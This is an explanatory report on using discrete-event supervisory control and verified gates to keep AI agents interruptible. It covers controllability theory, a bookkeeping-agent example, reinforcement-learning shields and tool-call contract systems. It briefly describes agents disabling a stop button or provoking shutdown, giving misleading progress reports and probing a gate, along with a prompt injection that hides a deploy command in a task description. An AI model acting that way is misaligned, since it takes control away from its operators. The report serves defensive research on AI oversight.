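# Can discrete-event supervisory control guarantee that learned agents remain interruptible?

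## What would it mean for a learned agent to be interruptible?

An AI agent is a program that uses a trained model to carry out a task over many steps, calling on software tools such as a database or a payment service. In the loosest sense, an agent is interruptible if people can stop it while it is running. Supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering that Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham began in the 1980s, deals with systems that change state when distinct events occur, such as a factory machine starting, finishing or breaking down. Given a model of such a system and a set of requirements, an engineer can compute a supervisor that keeps the system within the requirements by blocking some events. Engineers can prove that the supervisor works for the system as modeled, whereas proofs about the inside of a large trained model are rare. This raises the question of whether a supervisor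 placed around the trained model could guarantee interruptibility instead.

### The loop between the model and its tools

A language model by itself only produces text. Anthropic's developer page *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract. The developer specifies the available operations, the model emits a structured request for one of them, ordinary code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model reads the result and makes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it.

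The learned policy is the trained part of the agent that chooses the next action, and nobody has written a model of it. A proposal is an action that the policy has chosen but that has not yet been executed. The gate is the trusted software between the policy and its tools that executes or refuses each proposal.

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) develops a gate of this kind in detail. The gate matches each proposal to a step in a formal model of the workflow. The tool call runs only if that step is available at that point, the supervisor permits it and a separate check accepts the inputs. After a refusal, the policy receives an error message and may propose again, which requires another run of the learned model. The gate cannot block tool results or human decisions, so it must be able to handle them when they arrive.

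Gu and Zhu give the example of an agent that releases software. It plans a patch, runs the tests and a security scan, obtains human approval and deploys. An attacker hides an instruction to deploy immediately in the description of the problem. A rule in the agent's prompt, "never deploy without approval", is part of the same text that the attacker can write to, so Gu and Zhu regard it as only a request to the model. The gate blocks the deployment because no approval exists, regardless of the wording.

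The same holds for stopping. A developer can write in the prompt that the agent must stop when told to, and the agent may well comply, but that stop depends on the learned policy. A stop that works through the gate depends instead on the gate working properly. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) warns that a poorly configured harness (the software around the model) or an overly permissive tool can undo the benefit of a well-trained model.

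A gate can always stop the agent from taking new actions by refusing them all. The harder part of interruptibility is dealing with what the agent has already started, such as a payment that has left one account but not reached the other, or a job still running on another machine.

### Three demands under one word

Most people take interruptibility to mean safe halting. When the operator gives a stop request, the agent must reach a safe halt, a state in which it has stopped and left nothing harmful unfinished. An agent that stops immediately but leaves a payment half-finished does not meet this demand. Escalation is similar, except that the agent hands the decision to a human and waits safely for the answer.

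Non-interference requires that, before the button is pressed, the agent does not act to prevent or cause the stop request. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong raised the problem in 2016, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, for agents that learn from rewards. They point out that if the operator keeps cutting short a course of action that would have earned a reward, the agent may learn in the long run to avoid the interruptions, for example by disabling the red button. They want an agent that will not learn "to prevent (or seek!)" interruption. An agent that provokes its own shutdown, perhaps because that ends a task it does badly, also takes the decision away from the operator. An agent may also interfere without touching the button, for example by giving a misleading progress report.

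Orseau and Armstrong also use the example of a warehouse robot to explain why undistorted learning is a further demand, separate from both. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or do the more important job of going outside and carrying boxes in, for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and then a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Carrying therefore averages at most 0.5, less than sorting, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors. The robot doesn't resist anybody and stops whenever the human tells it to, but the interruptions have become part of the task it learns. Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that learns to act as if it will never be interrupted again, and they prove that some standard learning methods achieve this in the long run.

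An agent can meet any one of these demands and fail the others. The robot, for example, halts safely but learns the wrong lesson from being interrupted. An agent that is first interrupted after its training ends has learned nothing wrong from interruptions, but it may still abandon a payment halfway.

### What official and scientific definitions ask for

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which followed a meeting of researchers, companies and government bodies in May 2026, has a companion report on agents that lists interruptibility as Principle 8. Under this principle, the people in charge of an agent must be able to pause, redirect or stop it "safely" at any moment and reverse what it has done, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the means they use. This covers safe halting but only part of non-interference, because an agent could talk the operator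 out of pressing the button without tampering with anything. The definition doesn't specify what "safely" means, but under the attached guidance, whoever controls the execution environment must be able to stop the agent and must also undo its effects where necessary. Developers should build the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's reasoning loop, which in the terms used here means at the gate or beyond it. Principle 8 does not address how interruptions affect learning.

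Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, start from a different worry, that highly general AI may first appear as a network of many specialised agents. They want authorised overseers to be able to "safely stop both individual agent actions, as well as the overall agent execution". Stopping an agent does not stop the processes it has started elsewhere or the work it has delegated to other agents, so they also require a reliable record of both, which a single-agent definition can easily miss. They also ask for a safe way to resume if the interruption proves unwarranted. The paper's summary table reduces all this to "Reliable external shut-down mechanisms", which an ordinary power switch would satisfy. Tomašev and colleagues cite Orseau and Armstrong for the idea of interruptibility, but their own definition covers only what overseers can do and omits how the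 agent behaves towards the button and how it learns.

European law has the most exact wording about the end state. Under paragraph 4(e) of the European Commission's *Article 14* text of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it, with a "stop" button or similar means, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". Because the system must halt safely, an engineer has to design how it stops rather than just supply a power switch. The Singapore report quotes this clause only up to the word "button", which leaves out the safe-state requirement.

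Paragraph 4(d) adds a power to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. Reversal is separate from halting safely and harder to achieve, since a safe halt requires only that nothing harmful remains open, while reversal requires a way to undo what has already happened. Article 14 barely addresses non-interference. The closest provision is paragraph 4(b), under which overseers must remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

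These duties apply only to high-risk systems, "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 does not define a safe state. They are also not yet in force. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amendment has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 for those under Annex III of the Act and to August 2028 for those under Annex I.

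### States, events and supervisors

Checking whether a system halts in a safe state requires listing its states and specifying which are safe. Supervisory control theory starts with such a list.

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a 1989 survey by Ramadge and Wonham, defines a discrete event system as one that changes through abrupt events at possibly unknown, irregular moments, such as a customer joining a queue, a machine failing, or a data packet going missing. In its basic form, the theory ignores when events happen and keeps only their order. One run of the system is then a string, a finite sequence of events such as *start, breakdown, fix*.

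The usual way to describe all the possible strings at once is an automaton. Cai (2024), in *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, defines it by five components:

- Q, a finite set of states;
- Σ, a finite set of events;
- δ, a set of transitions, each a triple of the state before, the event, and the state after;
- q₀, the initial state;
- Qₘ, the marked states, which the designer declares to be good or desired.

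Cai's first example is an office printer with three states: idle, working and broken. The triple (working, breakdown, broken) means that a breakdown takes the printer from working to broken. An event can occur in a state only if the model lists a transition for it from that state. No triple begins with (idle, breakdown), so an idle printer never breaks down in this model.

The designer chooses which states to mark, and the rest of the analysis depends on that choice. Cai marks both idle and working, because either state is acceptable for a printer. Ramadge and Wonham use marked states for completed tasks and note that a system need not stop when it reaches one. For an agent that people want to halt, only the safe halt state should be marked, because if "working" were marked too, a run that never ended would count as satisfactory.

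The plant is the model of everything that can happen without supervision. Ramadge and Wonham divide its events into controllable ones, which the supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, such as machine breakdowns, which it cannot. For an agent behind a gate, the controllable events are mostly the tool calls that the policy proposes. The uncontrollable events are tool results, failures and human decisions, including the operator's stop request. In Cai's printer example, an office manager may specify that the printer never breaks down, but no supervisor can enforce this because it cannot prevent breakdowns.

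A supervisor is a rule that says, after each observed history, which events are allowed. Formally it is a function f from strings to sets of events, and every set f(w) has to contain all the uncontrollable events. The closed loop is the plant running under the supervisor. Its strings are built up one event at a time:

- the empty string, in which nothing has happened yet, belongs to the closed loop;
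- if a string w belongs to it, then w followed by the event σ belongs to it exactly when σ is possible in the plant after w and f(w) contains σ.

In this basic form a supervisor can prevent an event and can never make one happen.

Ramadge and Wonham's example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, with one-way doors for each animal. The supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never be in the same room, and it must always be possible for both to return to their starting rooms. The least restrictive supervisor that meets these requirements lets either animal leave its room first, then shuts the other in. It needs no information about where either animal wants to go.

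### A small agent as a running example

A plant with six states is enough to show most of what can go right or wrong when somebody tries to stop an agent. Suppose the agent does a company's bookkeeping.

The agent starts in W, where it is working with nothing pending. In T, it has a transaction open, and money has left one account but not yet reached the other. In D, a job that the agent started, such as a conversion of old records on a server, keeps running without it. In L, the agent is locked in because it has handed its task to an outside service under terms that oblige it to wait for an answer that may never come. H is the safe halt and the only marked state. B is the bad state, in which money is missing or records are corrupt, and the supervisor has to keep the agent out of it.

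| From | Event | To | Can the supervisor refuse it? | In ordinary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | work | W | yes | The agent takes a routine step that leaves nothing open |
| W | begin | T | yes | The agent opens a transaction |
| W | detach | D | yes | The agent starts a job that runs on without it |
| W | delegate | L | yes | The agent hands over the task and commits itself to waiting |
| W | halt | H | yes | The agent stops with nothing pending |
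| T | halt | B | yes | The agent stops in the middle of the transaction |
| T | done | W | no | The bank completes the transaction |
| D | finish | W | no | The job ends properly |
| D | crash | B | no | The job fails and leaves corrupt records |
| L | wait | L | no | Another moment passes without an answer |

The string *begin, done, halt* ends in H, as it should, but *begin, halt* ends in B. The same command, *halt*, is harmless in one state and harmful in another, so a supervisor that refuses it in T protects the safe halt by delaying it until after *done*. After *detach*, *halt* is no longer available. The agent no longer controls the job, and the supervisor cannot decide whether the next event is *finish* or *crash*. After *delegate*, nothing bad ever happens, but the only possible event is *wait*, and no path leads from L to H.

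The stop request has no row of its own because it can arrive in any state and does not itself change the accounts, the job or the outside service. Whether stopping is enough depends on the agent's state when the request arrives and the events that can still follow. A stop button that only ended the agent's activity would look equally successful in states W, T, D and L, but by the standard of Article 14 it is adequate only in W.

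The table also leaves out the learned policy. Its rows record what can happen, but not which proposals the policy will make or how often. The proofs about agent software in *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) likewise assume nothing about how the AI chooses its actions. They represent the AI as a procedure with no body, which may return any action of the permitted type at any step. The results therefore hold for both well-trained and hostile models, provided that every outside effect of the agent passes through the software that was checked.

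Under this standard, the bookkeeping agent's policy may propose any action in any order, repeat a proposal after every refusal, and time its proposals based on what it has seen of the operator. The supervisor can use only the table and the history of events. Which of the three demands (safe halting, non-interference and undistorted learning) can the supervisor meet for every possible policy?

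## How is a supervisor computed, and what is proved about it?

Safe halting is the first of the three demands to consider because it depends on open transactions and crashing jobs, which are already in the bookkeeping agent's table. The table has no rows for how the agent treats the stop button or what it learns from interruptions. To compute a supervisor, an engineer writes the demand as a set of acceptable strings and checks whether refusing events is enough to keep the plant inside that set. If it isn't, an algorithm shrinks the set until refusing events is enough or the set is empty.

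### When refusing events is enough

Let P be the set of all strings the plant can produce from its initial state, and let M be the set of strings in P that end in a marked state. A specification K is a subset of M containing the complete runs the designer accepts. For the bookkeeping agent, K contains every run that ends in H without passing through B, including *work, halt* and *detach, finish, halt*.

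A prefix of a string is any beginning of it, from the empty string up to the whole string. pre(K) is the set of all prefixes of strings in K, which are the partial runs that can still end acceptably.

The central definition concerns what uncontrollable events can do to such a partial run. K is controllable if the following holds for every string s and every uncontrollable event u:

- if s is in pre(K), and s followed by u is in P, then s followed by u is also in pre(K).

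Komenda and Masopust express the same condition as a formula in *Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*. In this report's notation, it is pre(K)Σᵤ ∩ P ⊆ pre(K), where Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events. This means that no uncontrollable event may turn a run that can still end acceptably into one that cannot.

The specification for the bookkeeping agent fails this test. After *detach*, the run can still end in H through *finish* and *halt*, so *detach* is in pre(K). But *crash* can also follow *detach*, and no continuation of *detach, crash* ends in H. *Begin* does not cause this problem, because the only uncontrollable event in T, *done*, leads back to W.

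### The existence theorem

A closed loop is nonblocking if, from every state it can reach, some path to a marked state remains. In terms of strings, everything the closed loop can produce must be a prefix of a run that ends in a marked state. The theorem of Ramadge and Wonham gives the exact conditions under which a supervisor can achieve this. For any nonempty K within M, there is a supervisor whose closed loop is nonblocking and has exactly K as its complete runs if and only if

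1. K is controllable, and
2. pre(K) ∩ M = K.

Ramadge and Wonham state this for plants that are nonblocking without supervision. The bookkeeping plant is blocking, since no path leads from L or B to H. Komenda and Masopust omit the nonblocking assumption, and the proof works without it.

Suppose first that both conditions hold. After each string s in pre(K), let the supervisor allow all uncontrollable events, as it must, and exactly those controllable events that keep the run in pre(K). The closed loop starts with the empty string, which is in pre(K). Every controllable event that occurs keeps the run in pre(K) because the supervisor prevents the others, and every uncontrollable event does so because K is controllable. The supervisor also never prevents an event that keeps the run in pre(K), so the closed loop produces exactly pre(K). By condition 2, its complete runs are exactly K. It is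 nonblocking because every string it produces can be extended to a run in K.

Now suppose that some supervisor achieves K without blocking. Its closed loop produces exactly the strings in pre(K). Take any such string s and an uncontrollable event u that can follow it in the plant. The supervisor cannot disable u, so the closed loop also produces s followed by u, which is therefore in pre(K). Hence K is controllable. Any string of the closed loop that ends in a marked state counts as a complete run and so belongs to K, which gives condition 2.

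Condition 2 is needed because a supervisor cannot change which states are marked. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a plant in which an event can happen once or twice and both resulting states are marked. No supervisor can make the double occurrence the only complete run, because the plant is already in a marked state after the first occurrence. Cai avoids the condition by using the specification to define which runs count as complete. The condition holds automatically for the bookkeeping agent because H is the only marked state and no event leaves it, so no complete run is the beginning of a longer one.

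### Why there is a largest solution

When K is not controllable, the designer has to use a controllable subset of it instead. There may be many such subsets, and some are useless. The empty set, for instance, is controllable because it has no prefixes for an uncontrollable event to follow.

Any union of controllable sets is controllable. Let K₁ and K₂ be controllable, and let s be a prefix of some string in their union. Then s is a prefix of a string in one of them, say K₁. If an uncontrollable event u can follow s in the plant, then s followed by u is in pre(K₁), so it is also a prefix of a string in the union. The same argument works for any number of sets. The union of all controllable subsets of K is therefore the largest controllable subset of K. It is called the supremal controllable sublanguage, where a language is any set of strings. Unions also preserve condition 2, so if K satisfies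 it, a supervisor can achieve the largest controllable subset exactly, provided that this subset isn't empty.

Cai illustrates such a union with an office printer that may break down only once. One controllable solution prevents repair after the first breakdown, so the office can only sell the printer. Another allows repair but prevents the sale and any restart after the repair. Their union allows both the sale and the repair and prevents only the restart after a repair.

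An engineer may merge sets of runs in this way, but merging the supervisors' rules can go wrong. Suppose one supervisor for the bookkeeping agent refuses *begin* and allows *halt* everywhere, which is harmless because the agent never gets to T. Another allows *begin* and refuses *halt* in T. A rule that allowed whatever either one allows would permit the run *begin, halt*, which ends in B.

Because a largest solution exists, Ehlers and colleagues can prove that if some nonblocking supervisor keeps the plant within a specification that satisfies condition 2, then there is a unique maximally permissive one, which allows every event that any other correct supervisor could allow. The result assumes that the supervisor sees every event, and uniqueness can fail when it doesn't. Maximal permissiveness has drawbacks, but it rules out trivial supervisors, such as one that refuses every controllable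 event. That supervisor would keep the bookkeeping agent out of B by leaving it in W forever, unable even to halt.

### The algorithm, run on the bookkeeping agent

Cai computes the largest solution by deleting states from the model. For a specification that forbids certain states, the procedure is as follows:

1. Delete every forbidden state.
2. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state.
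3. Delete every state from which no path through the remaining states leads to a marked state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither deletes anything.

The supervisor then refuses every controllable event that leads from a remaining state to a deleted one.

For the bookkeeping agent, the algorithm first deletes B because the designer forbids it. It then deletes D because *crash* leads from D to B and the supervisor cannot refuse *crash*. It keeps T because the supervisor can refuse *halt*, the event that leads from T to B. Step 3 deletes L because no path leads from L to H. Another round deletes nothing, so W, T and H remain.

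| State | What can still happen | What the supervisor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| W | *work*, *begin*, *halt* | *detach*, *delegate* |
| T | *done* | *halt* |
| H | nothing | nothing |

Every complete run the supervisor allows consists of any number of routine steps and finished transactions, in any order, followed by *halt*. The supervisor refuses the unattended job and the delegation before they start, because once either has started, refusing events no longer helps. In the model, this holds whatever the learned policy proposes. A path to H always exists, but nothing in the computation makes the agent take it, so a policy that proposes *work* forever still satisfies the table.

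The algorithm sometimes needs more than one round of deletions. Suppose the bank could pass a stuck transaction to the outside service, which would add an uncontrollable event from T to L. T survives the first round because L is still present at step 2. Step 3 then deletes L, so T now has an uncontrollable event leading to a deleted state and must be deleted in the next round. The supervisor would then have to refuse *begin*, and the agent could no longer open any transaction. Cai gives a similar example with a warehouse robot. Deleting one location leaves another without a route to the delivery point, and deleting that one forces the deletion of a third, until the whole upper route is closed to the robot.

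If the deletions reach the initial state, no supervisor exists. Ehlers and colleagues describe a coffee machine whose two recipes call for one or two grinding steps. If the supervisor can refuse a grinding step, it can enforce the recipes exactly. If grinding is uncontrollable, it cannot prevent a third step, and the problem has no solution. For an agent, this means that no gate limited to refusing proposals can meet the specification in that plant, so the designer has to change the tools or the requirement.

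The algorithm never deletes too much, because no correct supervisor lets the plant reach a deleted state. Suppose one did, and consider the earliest-deleted state that the plant can reach under it. This state cannot be forbidden, since the supervisor is correct. If the algorithm deleted it in step 2, an uncontrollable event leads from it to a state deleted earlier, and the supervisor cannot prevent that event. If the algorithm deleted it in step 3, every path from it to a marked state passes through a state deleted earlier, so the supervisor must either allow such a path or block. Each case contradicts either the supervisor's correctness or the choice of the earliest-deleted state.

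Wonham and Ramadge (1987) originally formulated the computation in terms of strings in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*. They define an operator Ω that takes a set J and returns the runs in K along which every possible uncontrollable event leads to a prefix of a run in J. Starting from K₀ = K, they compute Kⱼ₊₁ = Ω(Kⱼ) until the set stops changing. The resulting fixed point of Ω is the largest controllable subset of K. For the bookkeeping agent, the first application of Ω removes all runs that contain *detach*, and the second changes nothing. Runs with *delegate* were never in K, because none of them ends in H. If finite automata describe the plant and the specification, the sequence stops after finitely many steps.

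Some requirements depend on more than the current state. Cai gives the example of an office that wants to repair its printer after the first breakdown and sell it after the second. The printer is in the same broken state both times, so no rule based only on the current state can enforce this. Adding a second automaton that counts breakdowns solves the problem, and the algorithm then works on pairs of a printer state and a counter state. A rule that the bookkeeping agent may open at most five transactions between human reviews would need a similar counter.

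### From the first papers to the first factories

According to an insider's account in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018), engineers around 1980 studied discrete event systems mainly through simulation, with some theory of queues and random processes. They often drew no clear line between the controller and the plant, and had no general method for computing a controller from a requirement. Ramadge and Wonham (1982) presented their approach to a control conference in a two-page paper, *Supervision of Discrete Event Processes*. They called their controller a "supervisor" because it only prevented events, whereas a controller in the usual sense forces them to happen.

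Wonham and colleagues report that the response ranged from indifference to hostility. Computer scientists considered using finite automata trivial, and control engineers considered it impractical. An anonymous reviewer for a leading journal wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". A third journal eventually accepted the full paper, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), which reduced the question of whether a supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable language. The paper on the operator Ω appeared the same year. Engineers then tried the method on industrial problems and found that the models were too large.

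### What the computation costs

Synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of states. For a plant with m states and a specification automaton with n, Ramadge and Wonham bound the time to compute the largest controllable subset by a multiple of m²n². But Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, showed that finding a supervisor with the fewest possible states is intractable. A small supervisor would be easier for people to inspect, but Ramadge and Wonham suspect that a well-structured one is usually more useful than a minimal one.

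The number m can be very large because a plant made of N independent components with k states each has kᴺ joint states. In Wonham and colleagues' example, ten machines with five states each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint states. Ten copies of the six-state bookkeeping agent would have about 60 million. Each additional background job, open transaction or subordinate agent multiplies the number again.

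No algorithm is likely to remove this obstacle in general. Gohari and Wonham (2000), in *On the complexity of supervisory control design in the RW framework*, found it very unlikely that a polynomial-time method exists for plants with many concurrent components, or for specifications that combine many separate requirements. *PSPACE-completeness of modular supervisory control problems* (2005) shows that for plants described component by component, even deciding whether a supervisor exists is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These results concern the worst case, and engineers have found several ways to exploit the structure of particular systems.

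Modular synthesis replaces one large supervisor with several small ones, each responsible for one requirement. An event can occur only if all of them allow it. Ramadge and Wonham's example is a factory in which two machines feed a buffer and a third takes parts from it, with rules about the buffer and the order of repairs. A single supervisor for all the rules has 96 states and 302 transitions. Four small supervisors running side by side have the same effect and are much simpler to design.

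Small supervisors can conflict, however. Suppose one module prevents *halt* until the agent has filed a log, and another prevents the agent from filing a log until it has halted. Each module alone leaves a path to H, but together they leave none. To rule this out, the specifications K₁ and K₂ that the modules achieve must be nonconflicting, meaning that pre(K₁ ∩ K₂) = pre(K₁) ∩ pre(K₂). Any partial run that both modules accept must then have an ending that both accept.

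Requirements of the form "never enter B" always pass this test if every run that has avoided B so far counts as acceptable. The requirement that the agent can still reach H may fail it. An engineer can therefore split up the prohibitions freely, but has to check that the agent can still halt in the system as a whole. Wonham and colleagues note that this global check again takes exponential effort in general.

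Other methods make the global model smaller or store it more compactly. Su, van Schuppen and Rooda replace components with simplified versions that preserve the nonblocking property, so the engineer may not have to build the full product. Symbolic methods keep the full model but store it as a formula instead of a list of transitions. Wonham and colleagues compare this to writing the number 123 in three digits rather than as 123 strokes.

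Petri nets offer another way to avoid listing the joint states. A Petri net represents a system with places that hold tokens and transitions that take tokens out of some places and put tokens into others. Suppose ten bookkeeping agents may have at most three transactions open in total. The engineer adds a place, called a monitor, and puts three tokens in it. Every *begin* takes a token and every *done* returns one, so when the monitor is empty, no agent can begin. The number of tokens in the monitor plus the number of open transactions is always three, which can be proved without going through 60 million states.

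A monitor of this kind works only if the supervisor can disable the events that take tokens from it, as it can with *begin*. The monitor enforces the limit but does not guarantee a path to H. For example, if each transaction needed two tokens, taken one at a time, and the monitor held only two, two agents could each take one and wait forever for a second.

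## Does the guarantee need a model of the learned policy?

The computation for the bookkeeping agent used no information about the learned policy, although the policy chooses most of the agent's actions. Guaranteeing that the agent never enters B does not require this information, and the proof is short.

### A subset of safe runs is safe

Let L be the set of strings that the closed loop can produce, and let R be the set of strings that can actually occur when a particular policy makes the proposals. R is a subset of L, by induction on the length of the string:

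- The empty string belongs to L.
- Suppose that w has occurred and belongs to L, and that the event σ happens next. If σ is uncontrollable, the plant allows it after w, and f(w) contains it because f(w) contains every uncontrollable event. If σ is controllable, the gate has executed it, which the gate does only if the plant allows σ after w and f(w) contains σ. Either way, w followed by σ belongs to L.

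No string in L enters B, so no string in R does. A policy can remove runs by never proposing some permitted action, but it cannot add runs.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent's policy proposes *detach* twice, then *begin*, then *halt* in the middle of the transaction. The gate refuses both *detach* proposals, executes *begin* and refuses *halt*. The bank completes the transaction, the policy proposes *halt* again, and this time the gate executes it. The policy made five proposals, three of which could have led to B, but the actual run was *begin, done, halt*.

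The induction proceeds one step at a time and doesn't depend on how the policy chose each proposal. If a policy chooses at random, every run it can produce is in L, so its probability of reaching B is zero. An adaptive policy may base its proposals on earlier refusals, tool results or the operator's habits. Developers may retrain the policy halfway through a run, because the proof doesn't require the same policy at two successive steps. A hostile policy may know the supervisor's whole table and look for the worst permitted action, but it still can't execute a forbidden one. The proof does require a correct plant model and a gate that the agent cannot bypass.

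This argument works for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Any violation is complete after finitely many events, and no later event can repair it. The argument fails for nonblocking, because a smaller set of runs may leave out every run that reaches H.

Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that gates of this kind cannot enforce much more. Ray considers gates that never interfere with a policy that would have complied anyway. Such a gate can enforce a requirement against every possible stream of proposals only if the requirement is a safety property and the gate can recognise which partial runs are still acceptable. For example, no such gate can enforce the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. Once the payment has gone out, the gate cannot make the policy send the confirmation, and blocking the payment would interfere with a policy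 that was going to send the confirmation.

### Proving the surrounding software correct

The induction assumes that the gate follows its table. Moon and Varshney address this assumption with a proof about the software around the AI, which they describe both as a short abstract specification and as a detailed model of the program. In both, the AI supplies an action a in state s, and the software responds with a boundary event e and moves to state s′. A boundary event is either an outside effect or a record that the software rejected the action. A rule Π(s, a, e, s′) determines which steps are acceptable.

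Their theorem has three conditions:

1. In the abstract specification, every step satisfies the rule, whatever sequence of actions the AI supplies.
2. The two descriptions start in corresponding states, and for every step of the detailed model there is an abstract step with the same action, a related event and a corresponding state afterwards.
3. Whenever an abstract step satisfies the abstract rule, the matching detailed step satisfies the detailed rule.

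Every step of the detailed model therefore satisfies its rule, whatever the AI does. For any run of the detailed model, condition 2 gives an abstract run with the same actions. Every step of that abstract run is acceptable by condition 1, so every step of the detailed run satisfies its rule by condition 3. As in the induction above, the proof covers every sequence of choices the AI could make, including the one it actually makes.

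Moon and Varshney carried out the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, for a small agent framework called PocketFlow. Their version gives the agent four types of action. The rule allows the agent to read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps. Dafny then compiles the verified program into Python, which runs with a real model in place of the arbitrary one assumed in the proof.

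Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents. In four runs of this process, Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per workflow path. Of the three restrictions, only the step limit concerns stopping. It ends a workflow run after a fixed number of steps, possibly leaving a transaction open.

### Shields for agents that are still learning

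Researchers in reinforcement learning had used the same argument years earlier. Their agents learn from rewards by trial and error, so they have to try actions whose effects they don't know, and some of these may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) puts a program called a shield between the learner and its environment. One version gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. Another replaces the learner's choice only if it is unsafe. The first works like a supervisor, but the second goes further by selecting an action itself.

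Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by solving a game in which the environment chooses what happens, the system responds with an action, and the system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. The shield allows only actions after which the environment cannot force a loss. This computation corresponds to the first two steps of the deletion algorithm for supervisors. The shield only has to leave the learner at least one action at every step, rather than a path to a marked state.

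Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between one and two litres per second, up to one litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at two litres per second with no outflow would raise the level from 94 litres to 100. The learner can still learn how to save energy, which depends on a relationship between water level and heating cost that it isn't given.

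Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no learner acting through the shield can violate the specification if the model of the environment is right. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did afterwards.

The guarantee covers the policy and the shield together. If the shield always replaces a learner's unsafe choices, the learner may never learn to avoid them, and if it receives the reward for the replacement action, training gives it no incentive to avoid them. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training. The same applies to a gate around a language model. A long record without incidents behind the gate is poor evidence that the model would be safe without it.

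Later work made the connection to supervisory control explicit. *Follow the STARs* (2025) traces shielding to the monitoring of running programs and to formal supervision in engineering. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) shows that an engineer can design the supervisor without knowing how the agent updates its estimates of future reward, so changing the training method does not require a new supervisor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) extends shields to agents that see only part of their situation and notes that a shield cannot force an agent to visit its target states.

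Many newer shields limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent crosses a slippery grid next to lava, with shields set to risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. The shielded agents had only a few accidents, while an agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model of the environment, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate, and the subset argument had avoided relying on a trained component.

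### Contracts on the tool calls of language models

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents with a system called ContrAgent. Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep. Both are formulas in a temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "no refund before an approval". The formulas are built from simple tests of a tool call, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or how often a call has occurred. ContrAgent turns each contract into an automaton that follows the agent's calls and blocks any call that would permanently violate the contract. If a contract limits refunds to $42 and the agent proposes one of $50, the system rejects the call before it runs and sends the model an explanation.

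Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures. They used 40 tasks in each of seven areas, such as banking and healthcare. Some tasks involve a request that the procedure forbids. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is well behind current models.

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task (median) |
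|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Prompting and the second model both made the agent safer, but it also completed much less legitimate work. ContrAgent's 98% reflects a shortfall in a single area, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's scoring.

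A second test replaced the agent's model with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If safety does not depend on the policy, this should change how much work the agent completes but not how many forbidden tasks it carries out. With the procedure in the prompt, correct blocking fell from 94% to 45%. With ContrAgent it stayed at 98%, while completion of permitted tasks fell from 90% to 68%. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and the implementation began as that company's software, so independent replication would be useful.

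ContrAgent has no model of what the environment may do next, so it does not plan ahead as a supervisor does. If its only contract for the bookkeeping agent prohibits corrupt records, it allows *detach*, because the job may still finish properly and the contract is not yet permanently violated. If *crash* follows, ContrAgent has nothing left to block. A person who foresees this problem can write a contract against *detach*, whereas the deletion algorithm finds the problem from the table.

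Other recent systems use Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *LEANGUARD* (2026) has a proof that its checking procedure exactly matches the formal meaning of its rules. On a customer-service benchmark, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without it and none with it. Task success did not change significantly when the agents received feedback on refused calls. *Tether* (2026) checks the observed effects of an action, including network calls made by a script the agent wrote. With one set of rules for all tasks, it blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly flagged under 5% of harmless behaviour.

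### The burden moves to the tools and the environment

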